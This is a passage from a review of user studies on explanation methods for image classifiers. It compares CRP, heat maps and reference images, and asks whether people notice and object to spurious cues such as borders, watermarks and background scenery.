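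The groups also saw very different material. Workers with an ordinary heat map saw one map, while CRP users saw the four most relevant channels in the last convolutional layer, each with a heat map, the masked input, masked reference images and a suggested text label. MILAN, the automatic captioning method, generated the labels, and the researchers, who knew about the border, edited them where they thought it necessary. A label that mentioned an edge or a frame could almost have given away the answer, even to someone who ignored the pictures.

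The study therefore supports CRP combined with expert-edited labels. To find out which part helped, one group would need to see CRP without labels, and another the labels without images. Ordinary heat maps couldn't be labeled in the same way, because they don't separate the channels. Separating them is an advantage of CRP, but it makes the comparison harder to interpret.

Some of the heat maps were themselves misleading. Achtibat and colleagues noticed that LRP and Grad-CAM sometimes assigned a lot of relevance to the border for the model that didn't use it. SHAP, which estimates importance by hiding regions of the image, divided the border among many small regions, and hiding any one of them made little difference. A careful reader could have given the wrong answer from these maps, so the low scores don't necessarily mean that people read the maps badly.

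The most important limitation is that the workers knew what to look for. Someone auditing a new model doesn't know whether to search for a border, a watermark or a band-aid. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend testing their method on behaviour that participants don't know about in advance. A user study in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) gives participants a more open task. For one model, they look at the ten strongest image patches for each learned feature and mark every feature that doesn't focus on the correct object. The instructions mention snow behind wolves as an example, but participants have to find the actual cues themselves.

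### Noticing a cue and objecting to it

People may also notice a cue and not mind it. In *When more precision is worse*, Müller and Klausing (2026) showed 59 participants photographs of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI had judged whether each situation was dangerous. Each photograph appeared beside five others that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. Participants rated the AI's performance from 0 to 100.

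For each feature, either all five example images matched the original photograph or only two or three did. Three of the features were relevant to danger: the person's distance from the tracks, the direction they were facing and what they were doing. The fourth was the background scenery, which was irrelevant to danger. If all five examples had the same background as the original, this suggested that the AI was using it, so a critical viewer should have lowered the rating.

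| Feature | Rating when all examples matched | Rating when the examples varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance from the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

The participants clearly preferred examples that matched in the relevant features, but the difference between their ratings for matching and varied backgrounds was not statistically significant. For 40 of the 59 people, these ratings differed by less than five points, while 14 preferred matching backgrounds and five preferred varied ones. The result therefore did not come from strong opposing preferences cancelling out. When the people in the examples were at varying distances from the tracks, the participants as a group rated matching backgrounds higher. An instruction video had warned them that examples could be too similar and that this raised doubts about whether the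 AI would cope with other images.

Müller and Klausing argue that earlier studies, including the one on CRP, made the problem easier by using features that fit into a small image patch. A crop containing only a watermark shows the viewer exactly what to object to, but a background that appears in five complete photographs is less obvious, because the viewer has to notice the repetition and then conclude that it is a problem.

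The result doesn't show that people would overlook the background in a CRP explanation. CRP would mask everything except the relevant region, so the cue would be much harder to miss if only trees and gravel were left visible. The participants also gave a general rating and didn't have to say whether the AI had used the background. Some may have noticed that it had and decided that this did no harm, particularly as all the photographs came from the same railway testing facility and the backgrounds differed only superficially. But the ratings suggest that showing people a cue may not be enough for them to see it as a problem. Participants in the CRP study had to say whether the border had affected the prediction, but not whether it should have.

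Highlighting the relevant region can also correct a wrong impression. In a survey for *FaCT* (2025), people rated 46 collections of images from 1 to 5 on how clearly each represented a single concept. The instructions included a collection whose images all seemed to share the colour black, but the highlights covered only part of the black areas, so black couldn't be the right description. However, this kind of survey measures whether a collection looks consistent, and someone who named a collection of safes with faint watermarks "safes" would still find it consistent.

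### Real photographs and synthesised images

Some of the evidence for using photographs as reference images comes from an experiment in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020). Participants saw reference images for a channel, then chose which of two new photographs activated it more. They were right 92% of the time with photographs as references and 82% of the time with synthesised images. They were also faster and more confident with photographs. Only ten people took part, although each judged many channels.

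The new photographs were among those that activated the channel most and least, which made the task as easy as possible. This choice also gave real photographs an advantage over synthesised images that has little to do with understanding the channel. If the reference photographs all show dogs and the choice is between a dog and a plate, a participant can choose the dog because it resembles the references, without knowing whether the channel responds to fur, eyes or ears. A synthesised image might show only a furry texture, which is harder to match with a complete photograph even if it represents the channel better.

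In a later experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues covered part of a photograph. This largely removed this shortcut, because both choices showed the same picture. Photographs then lost their clear advantage over synthesised images, which suggests that much of the earlier success came from recognising similar pictures.

The second task is more relevant to finding spurious cues, because a watermark on a safe is a small part of a picture in which everything else also fits the class, so overall resemblance to the reference images doesn't help. In both experiments, people also saw reference images chosen by activation and answered questions about activation. In an equivalent test for RelMax, people would see the reference images for channel 361, then two copies of a photograph of a safe, one with the watermark covered and the other with the dial covered, and judge which change lowers the network's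 confidence more.
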